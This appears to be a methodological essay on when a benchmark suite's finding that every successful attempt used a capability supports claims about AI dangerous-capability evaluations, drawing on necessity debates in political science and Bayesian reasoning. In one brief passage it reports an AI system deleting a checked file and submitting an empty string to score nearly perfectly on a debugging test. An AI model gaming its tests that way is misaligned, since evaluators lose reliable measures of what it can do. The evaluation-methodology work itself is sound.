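# Which harmful tasks a necessity finding from a benchmark suite covers

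## What a necessity finding is and how a task suite produces one

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities by setting them tasks and grading the results. A benchmark suite is a collection of such tasks with a common aim. In a hazardous suite, the tasks stand in for real harms, such as breaking into a company's network. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute mostly reports average pass rates, the share of attempts that succeed, and that these averages can hide a lot when used alone. An evaluator who also examines how a system succeeded may notice that every success used the same ability.

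A necessity finding is the observation that every successful attempt in a data set depended on a given capability. A necessity claim is the stronger statement that no attempt in some stated population can succeed without that capability. A task suite produces a finding, but the people who decide what to do about an AI system usually want a claim.

An invented example shows the gap. An evaluator gives one AI model one attempt at each of 60 hazardous tasks. The model succeeds at 24 and fails at 36. The evaluator reads the records of the 24 successes and finds that the model used a certain capability, C, in every one. C can stand for any ability specific enough to recognise, such as lateral movement in cybersecurity, which is the ability to get from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

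### Necessity, sufficiency and average effect

C is necessary for success if there is no success without C. In terms of probability, P(C | success) = 1, meaning that all successes have C. In the example, 24 of the 24 observed successes have it. Equivalently, P(success and no C) = 0. If some attempts lack C, then P(success | no C) = 0 as well. Decision-makers care about this last form because it describes what happens once C is gone.

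C is sufficient if every attempt with C succeeds, so that P(success | C) = 1. The example doesn't show whether C is sufficient, because the evaluator has not yet looked for C in the 36 failures. A weaker and much more common causal claim is that C raises the average success rate, so that P(success | C) > P(success | no C). *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2026), a book on a method for identifying necessary conditions from data, distinguishes the three with examples from education. A high school diploma is necessary for university because a student without one does not get in, however motivated she is, but it is not sufficient because it does not guarantee her a place. Motivation makes admission to a doctoral programme more likely on average, but some unmotivated people get in and some motivated people do not.

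A condition is necessary if nothing else can make up for its absence. A capability can matter a great deal without being necessary. If the model had exercised C in only 23 of the 24 successes, C would not be necessary, even though it might well be the best single predictor of success in the suite.

A two-by-two table shows which observations bear on which statement.

| | C absent | C present |
|---|---|---|
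| **Success** | 0 (must stay empty if C is necessary) | 24 |
| **Failure** | not yet counted | not yet counted |

The two lower cells together contain 36 attempts. Necessity depends only on the upper left cell, while sufficiency would require the lower right cell to be empty.

There is some disagreement about how strictly to read "empty". Dul allows a reading on which C is "typically" necessary and the forbidden cell may contain a few exceptions, if they are rare and the analyst has checked that they are not measurement errors. That tolerance is sensible in social research. It seems less suitable for hazardous tasks, where an exception is a way of doing the harm without C, which other people can copy once somebody has found it.

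The contents of the top row also depend on what the grader counts as a success. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code), checks whether the agent completed the assigned work and whether the harm the designers specified occurred. An attempt must pass both checks to count as a harmful success. Every agent completed more than 89% of the tasks, while the rate of harmful success ranged from 50.7% to 72.0%. That rate excludes attempts that did the harm but did not complete the assigned work, though the benchmark reports a separate figure that includes them. Anyone looking for harm without C would want those attempts in the top row too.

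### Tasks, attempts and routes

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning, and intermediate results.

A route is a sequence of steps by which a given actor, with given resources, brings about a given harm. Tasks and routes do not match one to one. A task may be open to several routes, including some that the evaluator who wrote it never considered. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy, which got the user a better result but failed the test as written.

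With one attempt per task, the evaluator in the example sees at most one successful route through each task, even if others exist. More attempts would probably reveal more routes. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, ran a model ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench suite. Repetition also changes which tasks count as solved. If a model solves a task half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing a single attempt but only about a 0.1% chance of failing all ten.

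A set of 24 successes may also provide fewer than 24 separate pieces of evidence. Routes that share their main steps form a route family, and a second route from the same family adds little evidence beyond the first. Suppose that in 20 of the 24 successes the model stole a password, logged in and crossed the network in much the same way, and that the other four shared no main steps with those 20 or with each other. The evaluator then has closer to five observations than 24.

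### Three ways to score a capability

The evaluator in the example scored C by reading transcripts. Evaluators also use two other methods, and the three do not measure the same thing.

One alternative is to test C separately, which produces a score for the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) produced scores of this type for 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They gave each model an ability profile with levels on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science.

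Suppose only one model takes the suite, and it passes the test of C. A model-level score then counts C as present in all 24 successes and all 36 failures, so P(C | success) = 1 regardless of what the transcripts show. The same is true of any other ability the model has, such as translating French. A model-level score carries information about necessity only when the evaluator also tests models that lack C and can see whether any of them succeed.

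*V³AST-Bench* (2026), another suite for coding agents, avoids part of this problem. It pairs each of its 212 risk tasks with a "capability twin", a benign task with the same relevant workflow. For instance, a task in which a failing check blocks a code merge has a twin in which the checks pass. The agent attempts each twin four times, and a risk task counts toward the attack success rate only if the agent succeeded at its twin all four times. The same agent can therefore have different capability scores for different tasks. However, the twins test a whole workflow, so an evaluator who wanted to apply the idea to C would have to build twins that isolate C.

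Scoring C from the transcript takes a lot more work, but it gives a separate value for each attempt, and these values vary even for a single model. Ududec observed in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a conference talk on the AI Security Institute's methods, that current reporting covers what agents accomplish but not how. The institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study of 6,390 transcripts. With that many, evaluators rely on scanners, which are automated methods for detecting patterns in logs, some of them built on a language model.

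Dubois and colleagues suspected that models were refusing to carry out steps in hacking challenges, so they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few cases, and manual review then found clear refusals in other words. A scanner for C could similarly miss uses of C, or it could report C where there was none. If it misses C in a successful run, the run is recorded as a success without C, which should not occur if C is necessary, so the evaluator will almost certainly check it. If it falsely detects C in a successful run, it hides an observation that would have refuted the finding, because the run looks like an ordinary success with C. Evaluators have little reason to recheck results they expected, so the errors that survive will probably tend to favour necessity.

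The remaining method is to have an expert read the task and judge whether it demands C. This score is a property of the task, and the expert can assign it before any model attempts the task. Zhou and colleagues turned such judgements into written rubrics. The rubrics define demand levels for each dimension, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with sample items for every level. The researchers then had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 test items and compared its ratings with human ones.

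They use the ratings to predict failure. For example, they predict that a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four dimensions will fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the item demands level 4 on the second dimension and the model has only level 2. Its surplus on the third does not help. This prediction treats level 4 on the second dimension as necessary for the item, so it is only as good as the demand ratings. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the rubrics, describes a rating as indicating how much an ability "contributes to successful task completion". This is a weaker claim than necessity, because an ability may contribute a great deal to the usual solution of a task that can also be solved without it.

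An expert who rates a task has a particular solution in mind, but the model may find a different one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging test that scored an AI system on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty string and got a nearly perfect score. An expert would have rated the task as requiring debugging skill, but the system succeeded without using any.

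So the sentence "C was present in all 24 successes" could mean that the model can do C, that it did C, or that the tasks seemed to require C, and a reader of an evaluation report needs to know which.

### Exercising a capability and needing it

Even a perfect reading of the transcripts shows only that the model used C, not that it needed C. Similarly, a log of someone's daily drives to the shop shows that she can drive, but not whether she could have walked instead.

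Dul discusses a quantity that captures the difference, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, or PN. It applies to a case in which the condition and the outcome both occurred, and it is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred if the condition had been absent. For an attempt in the example:

PN = P(the attempt would have failed without C | the attempt had C and succeeded)

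The finding that P(C | success) = 1 sets no lower limit on PN. Suppose training gave the model a strong preference for a powerful general technique, so that it uses the technique even on machines where the factory password would have worked. Then C appears in all 24 transcripts, and PN could be 0 for all of them. Running one model once per task is about the worst way to detect this, because all the data reflect the same set of preferences.

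To learn about PN, the evaluator has to remove C. Dul describes an experiment that takes cases with both the condition and the outcome, divides them at random into two groups, and removes the condition from one. In the example, the evaluator might rerun 12 of the 24 solved tasks with C blocked and the other 12 unchanged. The unchanged group is needed because agents sometimes fail tasks they have solved before. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so some reruns would fail even with C available. If a single blocked rerun succeeds, the model did not need C for that task. If all 12 fail while most of the unchanged reruns succeed, that is decent evidence that this model needed C for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether a different model would have. Blocking C and nothing else may also be very difficult,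 given that Gekker and colleagues describe the capabilities under test as intertwined and hard to separate.

### How tasks get into a suite

Any claim that goes beyond the 60 tasks depends on where they came from. The target population is the set of routes the claim is meant to cover. The sampling frame is the list or procedure the evaluator drew the tasks from, and it may cover much less.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treat the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. They distinguish four ways of drawing it:

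- Random sampling defines a space of tasks and picks from it by chance.
- Targeted sampling defines a space of tasks and picks from it deliberately, with some strategy.
- Criterion sampling takes items from a larger set according to specified rules.
- Convenience sampling takes whatever is readily accessible.

The evaluator might have chosen the 60 tasks in the invented suite at random from a catalogue of 5,000, or picked ten from each of six types of attack. She might also have kept every challenge that took human teams more than an hour in a public competition, or used 60 tasks that a colleague already had on a server. The tasks, the transcripts and the score of 24 out of 24 could be identical in all four cases, but the grounds for generalizing to a 61st task would differ a great deal. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends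 that researchers who use a convenience sample or other non-random sample discuss what this implies for the generality of their conclusions.

The hazardous case is further complicated because the evaluator samples tasks, but the target population consists of routes, and the route an attempt takes depends on the model. A random sample of tasks therefore does not give a random sample of routes.

### Three claims from one result

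The example might support any of three statements, each with a longer reach than the one before.

1. In these 24 successes, the model exercised C. Careful reading of the transcripts is enough to establish this, whatever the origin of the tasks.
2. In the population of tasks that the suite represents, no attempt succeeds without C. This requires that the suite does represent some population, and that 24 successes are enough to go on.
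3. No route to the harm does without C, whoever follows it and with whatever tools. One counterexample route refutes this.

The difference matters because people use evaluations to make decisions. Gekker and colleagues think the process should be to identify the decision that depends on the evaluation, describe the threats, derive the critical capabilities (including bottlenecks for the attacker), and set a threshold at which each capability becomes dangerous. A developer who reads the finding about C might adopt a rule that any model that fails a test of C can be sold without further hazard testing. A regulator might respond to the same finding by ordering developers to withhold C, either by training it out of their models or by blocking requests that call for it.

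If statement 3 is true and nobody can supply C from elsewhere, both policies work completely. No harm can occur without C, whatever other abilities are present, and one test can replace 60. This is why a necessary condition is such an attractive point of control. If only statement 2 is true, the policies work against attacks like those in the suite. If the evidence supports only statement 1, the policies guarantee only that the model will not repeat those 24 attempts in the same way.

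Wrongly concluding that C is necessary causes two problems. A model without C passes the developer's check but can still do the harm by another route, which the developer is no longer looking for. Gekker and colleagues also warn that an overly strict evaluation places needless limits on a useful model. For example, security teams use lateral movement to test their own networks. Withholding that skill makes the model less useful to them, and it gives little protection if attackers have another route.

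Which capabilities are necessary also depends on who is acting. In the case Gekker and colleagues analyze, the attacker is a software developer who works at the target facility. They conclude that skill in researching the target from outside is not critical, because he already knows the facility. Similarly, a human partner may be able to supply a capability that an AI system would need if it worked alone. The harm could then require C without requiring the model to have it.

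There are four views on what would justify moving from statement 1 to one of the others. Some methodologists hold that an evaluator only has to examine the successes, because only a success without C could refute necessity. Their critics want the failures examined too, because a trivial condition, one that nearly every attempt meets, will appear in every success whether or not it matters. Sampling statisticians accept a claim about a wider population only if the evaluator drew the 60 tasks from it at random. Threat analysts would try to work out from the structure of the harm whether every way of causing it requires C, without relying on a sample.

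## The case for examining only the successful attempts

In the invented example, the evaluator read the transcripts of the 24 successes but not the 36 failures. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, which means collecting only cases in which the thing to be explained happened and looking for what they have in common. Statistics courses tell students never to do this, but a dispute between two political scientists produced an argument for doing it when the question is about necessity.

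### Geddes's objection

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, begins with research on why some developing countries grew quickly. Scholars tended to study the same five: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their workers while they grew, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. In this larger sample, slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, and the trend was slightly negative.

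She argues that a researcher who studies only the successes collects half the information needed, learning what the successes share but not whether the failures share it too. In the example, an evaluator who never opened the 36 failures could not tell whether C was a trivial condition that was also present in them.

Geddes's second example is Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In Skocpol's account, foreign military pressure causes a state crisis, which makes revolution possible. Geddes tested the link between foreign pressure and revolution on Latin American countries whose social structure matched Skocpol's description. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and either lost territory or was invaded, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. The table shows her coding.

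| | No such defeat in the previous 20 years | Defeat in the previous 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Revolution** | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | Bolivia 1952 |
| **No revolution** | all other cases | Peru 1839 and 1883; Bolivia 1839, 1883 and 1903; Mexico 1848; Paraguay 1869 |

Geddes left Cuba in 1959 out of the count because it only partly fits Skocpol's definition of a revolution. Only one of the eight defeats she counted led to a revolution, so she suggested that Skocpol would have reached different conclusions from a broader set of cases.

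### Dion's reply

In *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), a Portuguese translation of his 1998 article, Dion accepts this objection for sufficient conditions but rejects it for necessary ones. He reduces Skocpol's theory to the single claim that social revolution is possible only if the state is in crisis, and admits that this is a caricature.

A researcher testing whether a state crisis is sufficient for revolution should collect crises and check whether revolutions followed. Dion supposes that the United States had a state crisis in 1876. No revolution followed, so a crisis would not be sufficient, but a data set of only revolutions would omit this case. Geddes is right about claims of sufficiency. To test whether a crisis is necessary, the researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis preceded each one. The 1876 case is irrelevant to that test, because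 a necessary condition can be present without the outcome following.

The seven defeats without revolution are therefore irrelevant to necessity, but the two revolutions without a defeat do matter. Dion concedes that if Geddes coded Mexico and Nicaragua correctly, Skocpol's claim fails as a claim about necessity too. So a researcher doesn't protect her theory by looking only at successes. Here, the three revolutions in the top row of the table would be enough to refute it.

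Geddes herself points out that the coding is open to doubt. She set the bar for a threat higher than the pressure France faced in the late eighteenth century, so a country could be under enough pressure to satisfy Skocpol without having lost a war. She therefore does not treat a revolution without a defeat as disconfirming the theory. She allows that a looser measure might count Mexico and Nicaragua as threatened, but says it would also add dozens of cases of threat without revolution. Dion answers that those extra cases don't affect whether threat is necessary for revolution.

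He is right about the logic, but a measure loose enough to find threats nearly everywhere will find one before every revolution, whether or not revolutions need them. Dion thinks Skocpol would have the most trouble answering a critic who suspects that anybody could find a state crisis anywhere with a brief look. An evaluator could create the same problem by widening C from "lateral movement" to "use of a network".

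Dion finds both kinds of claim in Skocpol's book. Geddes quotes a passage in which Skocpol says that international pressures contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises. This seems to favour Dion's reading, since it is about what the outbreaks had in common. When an evaluation report describes C as "critical" or "key", it is similarly unclear which kind of claim is meant.

Dion also addresses the worry that a condition can be present in every success by accident. A graduation ceremony precedes every presidential election, but elections don't need graduations. The usual remedy is to compare election years with other years and drop any condition that is equally common in both. This removes graduations, but it also removes oxygen, which elections need, and keeps election-night television programmes, which elections don't need but which rarely air on other nights.

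In a hacking suite, the ability to read text is like oxygen, and a closing message that the job is done is like the television programme. An evaluator who compared successes with failures could discard the ability to read and keep the closing message. Dion concludes that researchers do not need such comparisons and that they do not guarantee a correct answer, although he grants that they may help persuade sceptics that a condition is not trivial. But graduations, oxygen and television would all pass his own test too, so examining only the successes can rule out some candidate conditions but cannot show that the remaining ones are necessary.

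### How many successes it takes

Each success that shows the condition should still raise confidence somewhat. Dion calculates how much with Bayes' rule, which combines a hypothesis's probability before new data (the prior) with how well the hypothesis predicted the data to give its probability afterward.

He compares two hypotheses, written here in terms of C:

- N: C is necessary, so every success shows it and P(C | success) = 1.
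- A: C is not necessary, but a share q of successes show it anyway, so P(C | success) = q.

Bayes' rule then gives:

P(N | data) = P(N) × P(data | N) / [P(N) × P(data | N) + P(A) × P(data | A)]

Dion begins with a prior of 0.5 for each hypothesis and q = 0.5. Suppose the first success shows C. N predicted this with probability 1 and A with probability 0.5, so:

P(N | data) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67

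Now suppose the first success lacks C. This has probability 0 under N, so the numerator is 0 and so is P(N | data). The result would be the same with a prior of 0.99, or after a thousand successes with C. One success without C therefore refutes necessity, no matter how much evidence for it the successes with C have added.

Each further success with C multiplies P(data | A) by another q and leaves P(data | N) at 1. With equal priors, the probability of N after n successes that all show C is:

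P(N | n successes with C) = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

For q = 0.5, this gives 0.67 after one success, 0.80 after two, 0.89 after three, 0.94 after four and 0.97 after five. Five cases are therefore enough to pass the conventional 95% mark, and Dion says that many comparative case studies already have about five or need only one or two more.

The calculation leaves out failures because both hypotheses concern only the share of successes that show C, so failures cannot favour one over the other. This is Dion's formal argument for selecting on the outcome, though another political scientist, Jason Seawright, disputes it.

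The result depends heavily on q. Dion did the same calculation for 81 combinations of prior and alternative. With equal priors and q = 0.9, his table gives 29 cases. The formula gives 28, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052 and 1 / 1.052 is just over 0.95. For the evaluator's 24 successes, 0.9²⁴ is about 0.080, so the probability that C is necessary is about 0.93, a little short of 0.95.

| Share of successes that would show C even if it were not necessary (q) | Probability of N after 5 successes | Probability of N after 24 successes | Successes needed for 0.95 |
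|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | above 0.999 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 293 |

If most of the 24 successes belong to one route family, the 24 count as about five observations, and the column for five successes applies. With q = 0.9, the evaluator's confidence is then 0.63 instead of 0.93.

The prior matters much less than q. If p is the prior probability of N, the number of successes needed for 95% is the first whole number at or above:

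n = ln[19 × (1 − p) / p] / (−ln q)

At q = 0.5, someone who initially gives N a 10% chance needs 8 successes, compared with 5 for someone who starts at 50%. For the person who starts at 50%, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the requirement from 5 to 28. It is therefore much harder to persuade someone who thinks the model would have used C most of the time anyway than someone who merely doubts that C is necessary.

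For AI systems, the second person often has a point. A model that habitually uses C could easily have a q of 0.99, and 24 successes out of 24 would then raise the probability of necessity only from 0.50 to 0.56. Even the figure of 0.93 comes from comparing necessity with a single alternative, that exactly 90% of successes show C. It does not rule out that 99% do, and for a hazardous task the remaining 1% could be enough for an attacker. A statistician could avoid priors by using the same 24 cases to put an upper bound on the share of successes that lack C.

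The calculation also assumes that the evaluator named C before she read the transcripts. Suppose she started with a list of 100 capabilities, none of them necessary, and each had an independent 90% chance of appearing in any given success. About eight of the 100 would appear in all 24 successes by chance. If she picked C because it appeared in every success, she should use a much lower prior probability that C is necessary, or test C on new successes.

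### Choosing cases on purpose

In *How to sample in necessary condition analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2024) uses the same logic to give practical advice about which cases to study. He describes two purposive designs, in which the researcher picks cases for what they can reveal instead of at random.

In the first design, the evaluator selects cases with the outcome and checks whether the condition is present. In the second, she selects cases without the condition and checks whether the outcome is absent. Both look for a success without the condition. If she has full records of all 60 attempts, the two designs must agree, because both depend on the same cell of the table. They differ when she collects new data. Under the first design, she would look for more successes, from any model, and examine how they happened. Under the second, she would find a model that cannot do C, or block C, and see whether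 anything still succeeds.

Dion reviews a dispute in which a researcher mixed up the two designs. Richard Lebow studied 13 international crises in which one side had tested the other's commitment and deterrence had failed. He listed four conditions that successful deterrence needs, found that eight of the crises met all four, and took this as evidence against deterrence theory. Dion replies that those eight crises are irrelevant, since a condition can be necessary for success and still be present in a failure. The other five crises did test the theory, because each lacked at least one of the conditions, and in all five deterrence failed as the theory predicts. Similarly, the evaluator can learn from failures that lacked C, but only that they did not refute the claim that C is necessary.

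Dul holds that a single contrary case refutes a strict necessity claim in either design. He says a case "supports" a hypothesis when it does not refute it, and he notes that unselected cases might still refute it. For sample size, he advises "at least one, but the more the better". In his book, he adds that support from one or a few cases is often not convincing for everything the claim covers, and he recommends repeating the test on other parts of the domain.

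A study of Japanese prime ministers used both designs. Dul reports that Fujita and Kusano proposed three necessary conditions for a controversial visit to the Yasukuni Shrine: a conservative ruling party, a popular government, and a perceived threat from China. Of the 22 cabinets between 1986 and 2014, five had a prime minister who visited, and all three conditions held for each. The other 17 had no visit, and each lacked at least one condition. These were all the cabinets in that period, so there are no unseen cases within it. Most researchers, and anyone who evaluates AI systems, have to generalize from the cases they have to cases they have not seen.

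### The school-shooting study

School shootings suit this method because they are rare, while cases without a shooting are countless. In *Studying Rare Events Through Qualitative Case Studies*, Harding, Fox and Mehta (2002) used two rampage shootings, at Heath High School in Kentucky and Westside Middle School near Jonesboro, Arkansas, to show how to study rare events in general. They proposed five necessary conditions: access to guns, a cultural script that presents a shooting as the solution to a problem, a feeling of being socially marginal, personal trauma, and a failure of the support system around the attacker.

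Dul's article and book describe the test differently. According to the article, the researchers found the five conditions in two shootings and then confirmed them in two others. The book mentions only one pair, which tested conditions the researchers had already identified. The cases that suggested a condition cannot also test it, because any two teenagers have a lot in common and every trait they share would pass. Under Dion's starting assumptions, two new cases that both show the condition raise the probability that it is necessary to 0.80.

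Lindgren and Thodelius (2017), in *School shootings in seven countries*, later examined 14 attacks that the earlier work had not covered. They chose every case for its outcome and deliberately picked cases that differed a lot from one another and from those in previous studies. This is good practice under Dion's approach, because cases that differ in most other ways share fewer accidental features. Lindgren and Thodelius concluded that the theory was generally valid, and found signs in all 14 cases that the attacker felt victimised or marginalised.

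The definitions changed, however. Lindgren and Thodelius's 14 cases included lethal attacks that were not shootings, and they describe one condition as access to weapons, whereas the condition in Dul's summary is access to guns. An attacker who had another weapon but no gun would refute the narrower condition and satisfy the broader one. Lindgren and Thodelius also dropped or widened several categories because their material, much of it produced by the attackers, lacked the information needed to apply them. These decisions were reasonable, but most of them probably made the conditions easier to meet.

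A more recent reassessment, *The New Social Roots of School Shootings* (Russell, Gordon and Thames, 2025), found that shooters' life histories showed a majority of the indicators across all the factors. That fits the theory as a description of what shooters tend to have in common, but it is weaker than a finding of strict necessity, which would require each condition, defined in advance, to be present in every case.

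### What a convenience suite can refute

The Nation's *Roots of a Rampage* describes how the National Research Council sent the research team to the two towns after Congress ordered a series of case studies, so the shootings were not a random sample. But if one of the attackers had held high standing at school and felt secure in it, the claim that a sense of marginality is necessary would have been false, however the researchers came to study him.

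The same holds for a benchmark. Suppose that the 60 tasks are the convenience sample from a colleague's server, and that in one of them the model logs in with a factory password and does the damage without C. Any claim that C is necessary that covers this route is then false. The claim was that no such route exists, so it doesn't matter why the task was on the server or whether it is typical, and a random sample of tasks would not have made the refutation stronger.

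The counterexample counts only if the task belongs to the population that the claim is about, the success does not come from a flaw in the test that a real target would not have, and the evaluator is sure that C was absent. Dion shows why the last requirement matters with an example involving the historian Robert Fogel. Economic arguments against slavery gained support in the United States between 1843 and 1857. Those years were prosperous, so this looks like a counterexample to the idea that economic arguments win votes only in hard times. But Fogel argued that the general prosperity had hidden a depression among northern workers, which would mean that the condition was present.

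An evaluator who rereads a surprising transcript might find C in a form that her scanner missed. She should write down what counts as C before she rereads it, so that she doesn't stretch the definition to fit the transcript.

Suites differ in how likely they are to contain a counterexample. If the tasks on the server came from a course on lateral movement, few of them may be solvable without it. A counterexample from that suite would count as much as one from any other, but finding none would be very weak evidence that lateral movement is necessary.

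### Where the successes come from

Dion and Dul both assume this problem does not arise. In Dion's design, the researcher draws a random sample from a list of all social revolutions. Dul assumes the selected cases represent the wider group to which the researcher will apply the result.

In Dion's formula, the assumption sits inside qⁿ. The evaluator multiplied 0.9 by itself 24 times because, if C were not necessary, each success drawn at random from all successes would have had a 10% chance of lacking C. Suppose instead that, without her knowledge, every task on the server can be solved only with C. Then each success was certain to show C whether or not the harm requires it elsewhere, so P(data | A) is 1 instead of 0.08:

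P(N | data) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Her confidence should stay where it began, even after 24,000 successes. Dion warns researchers not to choose successes by anything connected with the condition, but an evaluator can do so unintentionally. A historian can at least compile a list of past revolutions and draw from it, but nobody has a list of every successful route to a harm, because it would have to include routes that no one has tried.

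## The case for also examining failed attempts

Dion's calculation leaves out the 36 failures because it treats a failure as equally likely whether or not C is necessary. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues instead that every case in a carefully defined population bears on necessity, failures included, and that sampling from all cases is statistically more efficient than sampling only successes. When he reanalysed two well-known studies, sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis.

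### What necessity predicts about failures

The dispute is about marginal frequencies, the row and column totals of a two-by-two table. In the example, these are the number of attempts that succeed and the number that have C. According to Seawright, earlier authors could dismiss some cases as irrelevant only because they assumed that one of these totals would be the same whether or not the condition is necessary. He thinks this assumption is not generally appropriate.

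To illustrate the assumption's effect with invented numbers, suppose C is not necessary and a large population of attempts divides like this: 36% succeed with C, 4% succeed without it, 30% fail with C and 30% fail without it. C then appears in 90% of successes, which is the case q = 0.9 in Dion's formula. If C is necessary instead, the 4% group must be empty and the other three must add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be larger, but necessity alone doesn't determine which.

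If C is necessary and the success rate stays at 40%, successes with C rise from 36% to 40% of attempts and failures stay as they were. A success with C is then 40/36 = 1.11 times as likely as it would be if C were not necessary, while a failure is equally likely either way. This is Dion's position. If the frequency of C stays at 66% instead, the 4% of attempts that would have succeeded without C become failures without C, and only attempts that lack C are evidence about necessity. If neither total is fixed, the 4% might spread over the other three groups in proportion to their size. Each group then grows by a factor of 1/0.96, or 1.04, and an attempt in any of them is slight evidence for necessity.

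The table shows the probability of each observation if C is necessary, divided by its probability if C is not necessary. Numbers above 1 are evidence that C is necessary.

| Total assumed to be the same either way | Success with C | Failure with C | Failure without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frequency of C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Neither | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

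So Seawright is right that the irrelevance of failures is an assumption, not a point of logic. His claim about efficiency is less secure. With equal priors and the bottom row, 60 attempts that include no success without C give a probability of 0.92 that C is necessary, while Dion's method gives 0.93 from the 24 successes alone. The claim is more plausible for events like revolutions, where a researcher may run out of successes and have only failures left to add.

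The bottom row also causes problems in a benchmark suite. Failures count as evidence there because the expected success rate is 37.5% if C is necessary, instead of 40%. But the evaluator largely determines the success rate by choosing how hard the tasks are. Suppose she adds 100 tasks that nothing could solve. The model fails them all, and the probability that C is necessary rises from 0.92 to more than 0.99, although she has learned nothing about C. Seawright's requirement of a carefully defined population is meant to prevent this, but a suite assembled for convenience doesn't meet it.

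### Ravens, shoes and the replies to Seawright

Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, connects the dispute to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe seems to support the second statement, just as a black raven seems to support the first. The shoe should therefore also support the claim that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. "Every success has C" has the same form, with a success that has C corresponding to a black raven and a failure without C corresponding to a white shoe.

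The usual Bayesian answer is that the shoe supports the claim, but only negligibly, because there are vastly more non-black things than ravens. This answer assumes that the proportions of ravens and of non-black things don't depend on whether all ravens are black, so it matches the row of the table in which both totals stay the same. Clarke objects that Seawright's account is Bayesian but relies on an assumption that no Bayesian would accept. Seawright does depart from the usual answer, since he doesn't require either total to stay the same.

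The usual answer doesn't help an evaluator much, though. The shoe's contribution is negligible only because non-black things are so common, whereas in the invented population a failure without C counts for about as much as a success with C (1.13 against 1.11). The answer may not even work for ravens. Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, argues that although each shoe contributes very little, all the non-black non-ravens a person expects to see contribute a non-negligible amount together, unless we put severe and unmotivated restrictions on her priors. Evaluators should take this seriously because failures are easy to produce, and a few thousand tiny contributions could add up.

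In the other reply, *Watching Your Posterior*, Braumoeller and Goertz (2002) describe Seawright's technique as a fundamental critique of Dion's procedure and their own, and respond to it. According to Schneider's (2008) review, *Necessary Conditions*, which Goertz edited with Harvey Starr (2003), takes the opposite position to Seawright's. It holds that not all cases matter in a test of necessity, and that including cases with neither the condition nor the outcome gives flawed results. Seawright answered both comments in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2002), but Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, still found no agreement among scholars about which information is relevant.

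Sekhon points out that even after Seawright's article, the two revolutions without a defeat in Geddes's table still refute the claim that foreign threat is necessary for revolution. Whether failures can support necessity depends on what one assumes about the totals, and when the evaluator chose the suite's difficulty, it's hard to see what would justify the assumption needed to count them as support. A better reason to read the 36 failures is to find out whether C could easily have appeared in all 24 successes by chance.

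### Trivial conditions

Suppose the evaluator finds that the model exercised C in 35 of the 36 failures as well as in all 24 successes. Only one of the 60 attempts then lacks C. If C has nothing to do with success, that attempt is equally likely to be any of the 60, so the chance that it is one of the 36 failures is 36/60 = 0.6. The evaluator would therefore find C in all 24 successes more often than not, even if C made no difference.

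Now suppose that the model exercised C in only 10 of the 36 failures. Then 26 attempts lack C, and all 26 have to fall among the failures. The first does so with probability 36/60, the next with probability 35/59 because one failure is already taken, and so on:

P = 36/60 × 35/59 × 34/58 × … × 11/35 ≈ 0.0000000036

This is about 4 in a billion. Statisticians call the calculation hypergeometric, which means that it concerns draws from a fixed collection without replacement. A shorter way of writing it uses K for the number of attempts with C, and "n choose k" for the number of ways to pick k items from n:

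P(all 24 successes have C) = (K choose 24) / (60 choose 24)

With K = 34, the top is about 131 million and the bottom is about 36 quadrillion.

| Failures with C | Failures without C | Success rate of attempts with C | Chance that all 24 successes have C if C is unrelated to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 40% | 1 |
| 35 | 1 | 41% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 6 | 44% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 26 | 71% | 4 in a billion |
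| 0 | 36 | 100% | 3 in 100 quadrillion |

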